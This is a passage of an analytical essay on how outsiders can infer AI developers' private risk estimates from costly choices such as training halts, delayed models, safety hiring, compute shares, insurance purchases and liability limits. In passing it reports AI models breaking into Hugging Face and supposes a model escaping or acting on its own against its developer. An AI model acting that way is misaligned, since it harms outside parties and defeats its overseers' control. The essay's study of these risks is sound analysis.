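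How a firm lifts a restriction can be more revealing. A firm that was short of chips should widen access as it gets more of them, without changing the model, whereas a firm worried about misuse should wait for better safeguards. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, and Dianne Penn, one of its product executives, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. A chip shortage would give Anthropic no reason to make the model safer. Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive, because a cautious relaunch is also good publicity.

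OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely, but to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first. It also warned that its safeguards could wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Extra checks use more computing power, so they don't help with a chip shortage, and interrupting customers' work is poor advertising. Fear of misuse or of the model's own actions explains these restrictions better than a chip shortage or marketing does.

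OpenAI limits who can use Astra for hacking to guard against malicious customers, but it halted training mainly to guard against a model acting on its own. An outsider should not combine the two controls into one estimate of "cyber risk", because leaders could be very worried about malicious customers and fairly relaxed about the model, or the reverse.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

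Anthropic's new policy of 24 February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Its leaders may have come to think the risk was lower, or they may still have thought it was high but no longer believed that one company could reduce it much by stopping.

Anthropic gave the second explanation. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

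On this view, a pause could raise the total risk. Suppose Anthropic's leaders saw a 10% chance that some company's AI would cause a catastrophe, with their own models accounting for 2 percentage points of it. Pausing would remove those 2 points, but if a less careful company took Anthropic's place and added 3, the total would rise to 11%. Leaders who believed this would refuse to pause even if their company would lose nothing by it.

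The argument works only for harm that a rival might cause if Anthropic didn't. If Anthropic's own model escaped and ruined the company, Anthropic would suffer that loss whatever its rivals did. But Anthropic could still pause after dropping the promise if it saw such an accident coming.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because it made an exception if rivals did not match it. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to think the policy more binding than it was. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. The policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and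 Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

Meanwhile, the promise had become harder to keep. Anthropic said that some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A promise to stop until such security exists could mean stopping for years. Leaders who expect their models to reach the threshold soon also expect to have to stop sooner, so they could drop the promise because they had become *more* impressed by what AI could do.

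The company's other controls help decide between these explanations. Unlike a promise to pause, which costs almost nothing until the firm has to keep it, filters and security cost money every day. If the leaders had stopped worrying, they would probably have cut some of these safeguards too. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, although it had weakened its commitments on future security. The company also began publishing regular risk reports.

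This pattern fits a changed view of what a firm achieves by pausing alone better than it fits a fall in perceived risk. It also fits leaders who cared mostly about revenue, since they too would drop the promise that threatened revenue most and keep the safeguards that threatened it less. The change in policy is thus poor evidence for any particular value of *p*, and an outsider who reads it as a sign of complacency needs other evidence.

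### A delay without an incident

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay to the company's next model at the end of November. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from building and running models to safety work.

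Anthropic said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and its policy no longer contained a promise to pause. OpenAI's August halt is weaker evidence of private risk estimates because the company could have been only following its framework or cleaning up after a break-in. Such explanations are much less convincing for Anthropic's delay.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the six-week delay gave up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

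This is consistent with what the company said in February. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants to slow it down. A developer that is a few months ahead can delay by six weeks and still be ahead of a less careful rival. If other developers copied the delay, as Amodei hoped, Anthropic would lose even less of its lead.

A more useful comparison is with August, when the same leaders said that they didn't need a pause. Their calculation had changed by November. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that developers had to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. This statement is consistent with the control and came before it, which makes it more likely that the leaders' estimate of the risk had risen. However, the two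 decisions concerned different models, and leaders may worry more about a new generation of models than about the current one.

The other explanations remain possible. Anthropic had finished selling its shares by 19 November, raising $81 billion, so the delay came too late to improve the price it got for them. The shares still rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay. ABC News does not give a reason, and the rise may have been unrelated to the delay. But if the leaders had expected investors to reward caution, the delay could have been financially worthwhile even if they put the risk at zero.

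The essay also argues for new laws and presents Anthropic's own measures as showing that the company believes in them. If a company slows down partly to persuade Congress, the slowdown is weaker evidence of its fears. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is unconvinced by Amodei's wider claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see.

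One such circumstance would be a training run that was not ready. If the new chips or data were going to be late anyway, moving the start to January would have been a small sacrifice for Anthropic. Delivery dates and internal schedules from October would show whether the run was ready, and an investigator with access to the company should ask for them first.

### Gates that can fail

A review gate is most informative about leaders' private risk estimates when stopping is expensive, nothing but their own judgement forces them to stop, and a bad result actually halts the work. The last condition is the easiest to overlook because, until a model fails a test, a gate that would halt the work often looks the same as one that wouldn't.

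*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, alongside the delay, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. If the wait always ends after 14 days, whatever testers find, it shows that Anthropic's leaders think two weeks of caution are worth the lost time, but not how dangerous they think a particular model is. If bad results can extend the wait, each extension is evidence of what they believe about that model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's halt, saying in remarks reported by Axios that pacing development should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

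OpenAI's rule on alerts has the right form, since staff are supposed to pause a job if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. But firms with very different beliefs about risk could adopt that rule, and they would lose little by it if it never stopped anything important. A log of how often staff paused a job, how long it stayed paused and how often a manager overruled them would be much better evidence of what a firm believes. If a manager let a valuable run continue despite an unresolved alert, outsiders could see from the log when the firm refused to apply a control and estimate what pausing would have cost.

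Anthropic's delay will soon provide a test of this kind. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January. If training starts on time, outsiders will learn little, because either good progress or commercial pressure could explain it. An extension would take more weeks off the company's lead, and it would mean that its leaders had reviewed the results and found them inadequate.

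## Reading hiring and safety spending

AI firms rarely halt a training run, but they often advertise jobs and reallocate computers among projects. These choices usually cost much less than a halt, so they suggest only that the leaders perceive at least a small risk. They are more useful for working out which harm the leaders have in mind.

In December 2025, OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). Suppose the leaders feared a $20 billion accident and expected the new executive to remove 1% of the risk. The salary would then be worth paying if they put the annual chance of the accident at about 0.3% or more, so the salary hardly narrows down what they believed. But Altman named some specific worries in his post about the job: attackers using AI for hacking, the release of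 biological capabilities, and the safety of systems that can improve themselves.

The more specialised the post, the more it reveals about a particular fear. Suppose 95% of AI firms that fear theft by their own staff advertise for security engineers in a given year, and so do 90% of firms without that fear. The likelihood ratio is barely above one, so an outsider who thought it 50% likely that a firm had this fear should move only to 51% on seeing the advert. If 40% of the fearful firms and 10% of the others advertise for an insider-threat investigator, the ratio is four and the outsider should move to 80%. But a firm may also want an insider-threat investigator to keep trade secrets from rivals. Hiring a biosecurity specialist is harder to explain by commercial motives, because a chatbot's refusal to discuss pathogens attracts few customers.

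Leaders have to keep paying for a post once they fill it, so the size of a team shows how much they are willing to keep spending on it. Safety work also uses chips that the firm could have used to train a better model or serve more customers.

### Vacancies and managers' expectations

Managers generally hire because they expect to need people, so job postings can show what they expect before the financial accounts do. Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues tested this in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?* (2019), using listings from employers' websites. They followed 2,255 public companies from August 2007 to December 2016 and recorded daily changes in the number of open listings, according to *Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company's Performance* (Maxey, 2020).

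Companies that added listings tended to have more staff, higher sales and higher earnings a year later. Their shares also tended to do better in the two trading days around the change, even when the researchers left out days with earnings announcements or important filings. Companies that advertise jobs can be expected to add staff, so the sales and earnings results are better evidence that the listings reflected private information.

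These managers were predicting ordinary business, so the researchers could check the predictions a year later. Nobody can run the same check on fears of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A firm that expects to double in size will advertise more jobs of every kind, including safety, so an outsider should compare the number of safety listings with the firm's total.

Gutierrez and colleagues found that job listings predicted performance better when they probably represented growth than when the company was replacing people who had left. The preparedness job OpenAI listed already existed, and the company had moved an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024. The listing is therefore better evidence that the leaders still wanted the job done than that they had recently become more worried.

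### Hiring after a break-in

Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, compared the job listings of 1,435 American organisations that had suffered a data breach with those of about 88,000 that had not. They used a method called difference-in-differences, measuring how each breached organisation's listings changed between the six months before the breach became public and the six months after, then subtracting the change at the other organisations over the same period.

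After a breach, a firm's chance of advertising any cybersecurity job in a given month rose 2.1 percentage points more than at other firms. The difference was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 in the next three. Firms also advertised types of jobs that matched the type of harm. Hacking and card fraud raised the chance by 3.6 points, while the loss of laptops or paper records had no measurable effect.

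Firms also became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers or public relations staff. Bana and colleagues call this hiring symbolic and compare it to putting up a burglar alarm sticker, whereas hiring security staff is more like installing the alarm. If an AI firm responds to an accident by hiring a new head of communications, its leaders may be more worried about bad publicity than about another accident.

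Firms that later suffered a breach had been no more likely than other firms to advertise security jobs beforehand, so if their managers expected a breach, they didn't hire for it. If an AI firm hired security staff after the break-ins of July 2026, that is evidence that it reacted to them, not that it foresaw them. OpenAI's preparedness listing is better evidence of foresight, since it mentioned cybersecurity about seven months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. But its value as evidence is limited, because OpenAI had said earlier that month that its upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

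These effects are small, so a lack of hiring is weak evidence about how worried a firm is. If half of the breached firms would have advertised a security job in a given month anyway, the breach raised that share to about 52%, although it must have made many managers more worried. Some firms probably turned to contractors, who would not show up in the listings.

Firms can also respond by buying software. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations hit by ransomware in 2019 or 2020 with 102 organisations of similar size in the same industries that were not hit. The average number of security products more than doubled in both groups between 2018 and 2022, so a researcher who looked only at the victims would have attributed growth to the attacks that was happening anyway.

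The attacks had a clearer effect on the range of protection. The victims had an average of 1.31 of the four most important kinds of security product before the attacks and 1.91 afterwards, while the other firms' average fell from 1.41 to 1.37. The victims' average therefore rose by 0.64 relative to the other firms' average. An outsider studying an AI firm might similarly learn more from its hiring a first specialist in a new subject than from its hiring a tenth engineer in an old one.

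### Reorganisations and resignations at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI moved all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the post. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had put safety under a research leader. The new reporting line alone doesn't show whether safety staff will be closer to important decisions or will answer to someone whose main concern is faster progress.

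The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, which the company denied. But according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), in both accounts senior staff in existing teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

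These are nearly the same dangers Altman had named in December, so the leaders seem to have been worried about much the same things. If the number of staff also stayed the same, the reorganisation saved little money and is weak evidence that the leaders had become less afraid. It may still have made the control less effective, since no single team was responsible for the whole problem. Anyone who reads the reorganisation as complacency also has to explain why the same leaders stopped reinforcement learning on their newest models at about the same time, at far greater cost.

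Resignations are evidence mainly about the people who resign. Jacob Coxon gave a reason when he left Anthropic in September, and so did some of Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI in 2020. Rogelberg reports that the founders left partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. They also started a competitor, so fear was probably not their only motive. Several other OpenAI employees have since moved to Anthropic, according to *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026). Someone who leaves one AI developer for another may think the old employer careless, or may have had a better offer, but probably doesn't think all AI development should stop.

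PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Heidecke left during a larger leadership shake-up. Someone who leaves at such a time may be alarmed about safety, dislike a new boss or want to do something else. How quickly the company's leaders fill the post is better evidence of their own views. OpenAI named Jain as interim head of safety systems when it announced the change, which suggests that its leaders did not regard the post as dispensable.

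### Six percent of research computing

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure doesn't measure safety's share of the company's total spending.

The share of computing used for safety may also understate the effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing than training frontier models. If each safety researcher used an eighth as much computing as each other researcher, safety researchers could make up about a third of the research staff while using 6% of the computing.

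Counting people can be just as misleading. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's monitoring software picks out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers. The company could therefore monitor twice as much activity with almost no new hires.

The share also depends on what the firm counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that regulators could use to limit the computing spent on making AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel work to escape such a limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than exempt real capability research. A company choosing its own definition has an incentive to count borderline work as safety instead. OpenAI, for example, could sharply raise its safety share just by including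 the computing used for its new monitoring.

A series of figures under one definition would be more useful than a figure for a single week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures like these. They could then check whether the share rose after November, when Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. If those employees had been working on the next model, the move is stronger evidence of worry than 100 new hires would be, because the company gave up their work on that model as well as paying their salaries.

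### Safety work that pays for itself

Much safety work also improves the product. Alignment research can make a model better at following instructions, and security stops rivals from stealing it. Tsoy's model of AI suppliers showed why a firm might pay for some of this work even if it didn't fear catastrophe. The commercial case has probably grown stronger since July, because businesses have reason to avoid an AI agent that might break into someone else's network.

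Suppose an AI lab raises its annual safety budget by $300 million because banks will not buy its models without better security. If the banks' contracts bring in that much extra profit, the increase is no evidence that the lab's leaders have become more worried about an accident.

A low budget is just as hard to interpret, because the firm may be unable to find the right people. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports that demand for cybersecurity workers in the G7 countries was 9.5% higher in the six months to March than a year earlier. The share of listings asking for AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5%. A laboratory competing for the same people could advertise a well-paid post for months without filling it. An outsider should therefore record how long each listing stays open and whether the firm raises the pay.

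The leaders may also doubt that more money would help, which makes *e* small. They could reasonably say that they are waiting to see which kinds of safety research work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives some reason to question this excuse. It models a laboratory that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much customers lose and how long progress is delayed. In this model, the laboratory loses little by committing to a safety share before it knows how well the research will work, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

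In the same model, a division of computing can reveal little about the beliefs behind it. Moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the chance starts lower. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also takes computing from capability research. Someone who expected catastrophe and someone who thought it fairly unlikely could therefore sensibly choose the same approach. Gan's regulator has a fixed limit on what customers can lose, and the beliefs of a firm that set itself a similar limit would be equally hard to infer.

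### Comparing a firm with its own past

An outsider can reduce some of these problems by comparing a firm with itself a year earlier. Suppose the invented laboratory has 5% of its technical staff working on safety, while a rival has 10%. The rival's leaders may be more worried, or they may count work on spam filters as safety work. A year later, the rival is still at 10% and the laboratory has reached 8%. If neither has changed what it counts, a difference in definitions can't explain the laboratory's rise.

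It helps to separate work that customers would pay for from work they mostly wouldn't, such as research on stopping a model from escaping.

| Invented laboratory | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Safety work that customers would pay for | 40 | 90 |
| Safety work with little commercial value | 10 | 30 |

Most of the new safety staff are in the commercial group, and hiring them is little evidence that the laboratory's leaders fear an accident. The other group would have grown from 10 people to 15 if it had only kept pace with the laboratory, but it has 15 more than that. At $1 million a year each, these extra 15 are worth the money if the leaders expect them to remove 5% of the risk of a $20 billion accident and put that risk at 1.5% a year or more.

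This doesn't prove that the leaders have become more worried since the first year. A research breakthrough might have made the extra staff more useful, or the laboratory might have found specialists it had wanted all along. The laboratory may also have more to lose. A firm whose valuation has almost tripled, as OpenAI's has since 2025, can justify almost three times as much spending on the same risk.

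Comparing the laboratory's change with changes at similar firms, as the breach studies did, would remove the effect of anything that happened to all of them, such as a new demand from customers. But it would also remove the effect of any fear they had all come to share. If the July break-ins frightened the leaders of every AI developer equally, and they all hired accordingly, the comparison would show no difference.

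## Reading insurance and contract terms

A firm that privately expects losses should want more insurance cover at a given price, and an insurer that expects them should raise the price or refuse to sell. The amount of cover is therefore evidence of what the firm believes, while the price is mostly evidence of what the insurer believes.

Suppose an insurer charges an AI laboratory $2 million a year for $100 million of cover against a break-out, and any break-out would use up the full amount. A risk-neutral laboratory should buy only if it puts the annual chance of a break-out at 2% or more. A laboratory that dreads the loss might buy at a lower probability, as Sydnor's homeowners may have done. If the insurer keeps 30% of the premium for costs and profit, it expects to pay out $1.4 million a year, so its own estimate is 1.4%.

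If the insurer raises the price to 5 cents per dollar of cover, a laboratory that puts the chance at 3% should cancel its policy, even though it is as worried as before. Someone who sees only the total premium can't tell whether the buyer thinks the chance is at least 2% or at least 5%, because $10 million a year buys $500 million of cover at 2 cents or $200 million at 5 cents.

### Directors who expect lawsuits

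Companies buy directors' and officers' liability insurance to protect their leaders against lawsuits over how they ran the business. The most expensive suits usually come from shareholders who have lost money. Leaders who privately think their company's shares are overpriced therefore have a reason to buy more cover before selling those shares to the public.

Chalmers, Dann and Harford (2002), in *Managerial Opportunism?*, tested this on 72 American companies that went public between 1992 and 1996, using confidential data on how much cover each company bought and what it cost. Companies that bought more cover when they went public had worse share returns over the next three years. American companies seldom disclose these policies, so the managers were probably not buying cover to impress anyone. The study is an encouraging precedent for inferring private beliefs from private choices.

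The study is also small. Boyer (2012), in *Insurer Information, Insiders and Initial Public Offering*, points out that all 72 companies bought their insurance through the same broker, so the sample left out companies that chose to have none. The insurance may also have caused some of the poor returns, if it made managers less afraid of lawsuits and therefore less careful.

Another possibility is that firms buy insurance out of habit. *Is the Demand for Corporate Insurance a Habit?* (Boyer, 2003) found that the best predictor of a Canadian company's cover was its cover the year before. The company's finances and governance made no apparent difference, and there was no sign that managers were exploiting private information. But habit is a less convincing explanation for companies that are about to sell shares. *Does Mandatory Disclosure of Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance Curb Managerial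 Opportunism?* (Boubakri and Ghalleb, 2008) found that listed Canadian companies issuing more shares changed their cover around the time of the sale. Again, those with more cover did worse afterwards, even though Canadian companies have to publish the details of these policies.

A company's purchase of directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance may reflect the owners' beliefs as well as the managers'. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and the Demand for D&O Insurance by Listed Companies* (Egger, Radulescu and Rees, 2014) models a company whose owners want to sell their shares to overoptimistic newcomers and need the managers' help. The managers worry that the newcomers will sue them. The owners can't credibly promise to pay the legal costs, because they will have sold their shares by then, so they have the company buy insurance in advance. If the model is right, the purchase still shows that insiders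 thought the shares were overpriced.

#### What the insurers knew

According to Boubakri and Ghalleb, the insurers in the American study did not charge more to the companies that later did badly. If so, the buyers knew something that the insurers had missed. Boyer and Stern (2014), however, found in *D&O insurance and IPO performance* that insurers charged more per dollar of cover to companies whose shares then did badly in their first year. Insurers read a company's application, study its accounts and interview its senior managers, so they can learn things that investors don't know. Boyer found that the price stopped predicting returns after the first year, probably because investors had caught up.

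The price of this insurance can therefore be a useful second opinion on a company, because the insurer has looked inside it and has money at stake. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of rising costs for directors' cover. That could mean insurers were worried about Anthropic in particular, but going public raises the risk of shareholder lawsuits at any company.

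To learn what the directors believed, an outsider would need to know how much liability insurance they bought before the November share sale. One part of a typical policy pays directors personally when the company cannot or will not. An unusually large amount of that cover might mean that they feared bankruptcy, but it would not show that they feared human extinction, since no one would be left to bring a claim.

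### The limit on nuclear liability

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI, because the worst accidents could cost more than any company can pay. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what the industry would owe the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site now carries $500 million of commercial insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or slightly more with a surcharge, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public.

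The limit amounts to a subsidy, because without it the owners would have to buy more insurance or bear more risk themselves. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated its value from insurance prices. They started with what insurers charged to cover the first $160 million of damage and an official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used these two figures to fit a curve showing how likely accidents of each size were, then used the curve to estimate the expected damage above the limit. They put the subsidy at $60 million a year per reactor when the limit was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised the limit to $7 billion in 1988.

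Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment on the earlier article, showed that these figures were between four and ten times too high. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents causing less than $160 million of damage in total. In fact, the insurers paid the first $160 million of *any* accident. If *q* is the damage in millions of dollars and *f*(*q*) is the annual probability density of an accident of that size, the correct condition is

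∫ min(*q*, 160)·*f*(*q*) d*q* = 0.28

where 0.28 stands for the $280,000 a year that insurers expected to pay out per reactor. The same premium now has to cover part of the large accidents as well as the small ones, so accidents must be less likely than Dubin and Rothwell thought. The corrected subsidy was $13.3 million under the old limit and $2.3 million under the new one.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability*, also applied the method to a reactor in Ontario, where the law limited liability to C$75 million. The operator paid C$125,000 a year for insurance, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes assumed that C$87,500 of this was for expected claims. Because experts disagreed about the worst case, the paper repeated the calculation for ten combinations of size and probability. The table gives the subsidy in millions of Canadian dollars per reactor per year.

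| Damage in the worst case | Annual chance of 1 in a million | Annual chance of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| $10 billion | 14.7 | 16.3 |
| $20 billion | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| $40 billion | 64.9 | 69.6 |
| $100 billion | 164 | 208 |

The highest answer is about 300 times the lowest, even though the premium is the same in every case. A 1-in-100,000 chance of $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of only $100,000 a year, so most of the $16.3 million must come from other parts of the fitted curve, where there was very little evidence. The price of insurance against a modest loss is therefore almost no evidence of how likely the insurer thinks a catastrophe is.

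Heyes later disowned both sets of American estimates, including his own, calling them "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed" in the magazine Regulation (2002). The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of an accident, and he thought no such person existed. He called this "symmetric ignorance", with insurers knowing no more than anyone else. A premium set in ignorance still shows what risk the insurer was willing to take at that price, but it would be a mistake to treat it as inside knowledge or as the nuclear operator's own estimate.

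### Does wanting a limit mean fearing an accident?

The nuclear industry still considers the liability limit necessary for building new reactors in the United States. Two critics, the physicists Ramana and Raju, note that Westinghouse expects a large release of radiation from its AP1000 reactor only once in 50 million years. They ask why companies that sell such safe reactors take extreme precautions to avoid paying for an accident.

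India provided a test in 2010, when it passed a law that let the operator of a nuclear plant recover compensation from its suppliers after an accident. The head of General Electric said the company would not risk building there, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and Power Magazine described the rule as a major deterrent to American suppliers. In 2015, the two governments tried to solve the problem with an insurance pool. CSIS's *Back in Play* explains that the pool failed largely because companies worried about its cost and would still have faced some liability. A law that took effect on 21 December 2025 then removed operators' right to claim from suppliers unless a contract provides for it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*.

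These companies gave up possible sales, which is better evidence than lobbying. Suppose a supplier could have sold India six reactors, each lasting 60 years, for a total profit of $1 billion. By Westinghouse's figure, the chance of a large release over those 360 reactor-years is about 0.0007%. If a release would cost the supplier $100 billion, its expected loss is only about $720,000. Refusing the sale to avoid that loss would make sense only if the supplier thought the chance was at least 1%, about 1,400 times higher.

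Ramana and Raju have a point, since a supplier that fully believed the published figure would need another reason to stay away. But there were several. The law could also have exposed suppliers to claims over smaller accidents or the operator's mistakes, and they may not have trusted the courts to assign blame fairly. Accepting liability in India might have encouraged other countries to demand it. The lost profit may have been small, since nuclear power in India costs nearly twice as much as solar power with storage.

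Russia did build reactors in India, but its supplier belongs to the state, which can absorb a loss that would ruin a private company. Its willingness to build therefore doesn't show that it had more faith in its reactors than private suppliers had in theirs. The American Nuclear Society's *The Russians are coming to India and so are the French* relays a prediction that the Russians would add a risk premium to the price of each reactor if India insisted on its nuclear liability law. A quoted premium would have been much better evidence of their estimate of the risk than their decision to build.

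Merely asking for a limit is weaker evidence, because a limit would benefit any firm that thinks an accident is possible, and asking takes little effort. Even at the corrected $2.3 million per reactor, the American subsidy was worth almost $240 million a year to the 103 reactors then covered, which would justify a great deal of lobbying by people who thought their reactors were very safe. The industry's lobbying is therefore weak support for Heyes's argument that its lobbyists must think the subsidy is large, or they wouldn't work so hard to keep it.

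The demand for limited liability may also come from investors or lenders. Dick Cheney, then the American vice-president, said that without the law "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". If banks refuse to lend without a limit, a utility has to ask for one whatever its engineers believe about the risk. Likewise, an AI developer's lobbying for limited liability would show that it considers a large accident possible, but not that it considers one likely.

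### Why insurers exclude AI

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. An exclusion is a clause stating that the insurer will not cover a named kind of loss. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

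These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and the excluded losses include those from a chatbot's false statements about a real person. The exclusions reflect the beliefs of insurers rather than AI developers, and they have little to do with catastrophe.

An insurer's refusal to cover AI losses doesn't show that it thinks they are likely. The insurer in Cohen and Einav's study had the records of more than 100,000 drivers, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents. Suppose an insurer thinks that a firm's annual chance of a large AI loss could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. If it charges every firm as though the chance were 2.5%, firms that know they are safer may leave, and the insurer will lose money on the ones that remain, so it may be wiser not to sell the cover at all. A developer could then have good private evidence that its risk was 0.1% and still find nobody willing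 to insure it.

Insurers also worry about many customers having losses at once. An insurer with 1,000 policies that each pay $10 million, and a 1% annual chance of a claim on each, expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will very rarely have to pay more than $200 million in a year. But if all the customers use the same AI model, one flaw could affect them all, and the insurer would face a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. It might refuse to cover the shared model while covering the independent risks, even though it thinks a claim is equally likely on any policy.

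An exclusion can also mean that the loss is covered elsewhere. American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson system already provides for them.

### Anthropic's warning about insurance

The insurance passage in Anthropic's prospectus is more directly about catastrophe. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a warning that such losses could be beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Liberty's head of cyber insurance called the warning a signal in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026).

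If it is a signal, it mainly signals the size of the loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers will cover roughly $20 billion for a single company, so a $50 billion accident would exceed their capacity however unlikely the leaders thought it was. The reference to expertise suggests that missing data is part of the problem.

Having little insurance wouldn't show that the leaders were confident either. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could pay for most accidents itself and avoid paying an insurer's costs and profit. Sellers notes that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so the company has already had to pay for some losses itself. The leaders may not have expected such a large claim, or they may have looked for more insurance and found none at a reasonable price.

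The company's correspondence with insurers would help to settle this. Suppose Anthropic had offered to pay $300 million a year for $10 billion of cover, and every insurer had refused. No policy would exist, but the offer would suggest that its leaders either put the annual chance of such a loss at 3% or more, or feared it enough to overpay. An investigator should therefore ask for applications and rejected quotes as well as policies. Companies also have a reason to be truthful in applications, because an insurer may refuse to pay if it was misled.

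### Promises to customers

An indemnity is a contractual promise to pay the other side's losses from a stated cause. Anthropic's prospectus discloses that some of its indemnities have no upper limit. This may not show great confidence in its product overall, because the indemnity in its standard commercial terms covers intellectual property. For example, if someone sues a paying customer because Claude's output infringed a copyright, Anthropic promises to defend the customer and pay the damages. Contracts it negotiates with large customers may promise more.

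Offering a copyright indemnity puts an upper limit on how likely a firm's leaders think a loss is. If the indemnity brings in an extra $500 million of profit a year, and the worst outcome is a $10 billion copyright bill, offering it makes sense if they put the annual chance of that bill below 5%. That estimate is about judges and copyright law, so someone who expected AI to cause a catastrophe could easily share it.

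For most other claims, the standard terms cap either side's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A bank that pays $2 million a year for Claude could recover at most $2 million if an agent's mistake cost it $100 million. Software companies commonly use such caps whether or not they are worried, so the cap doesn't show that Anthropic expects such mistakes.

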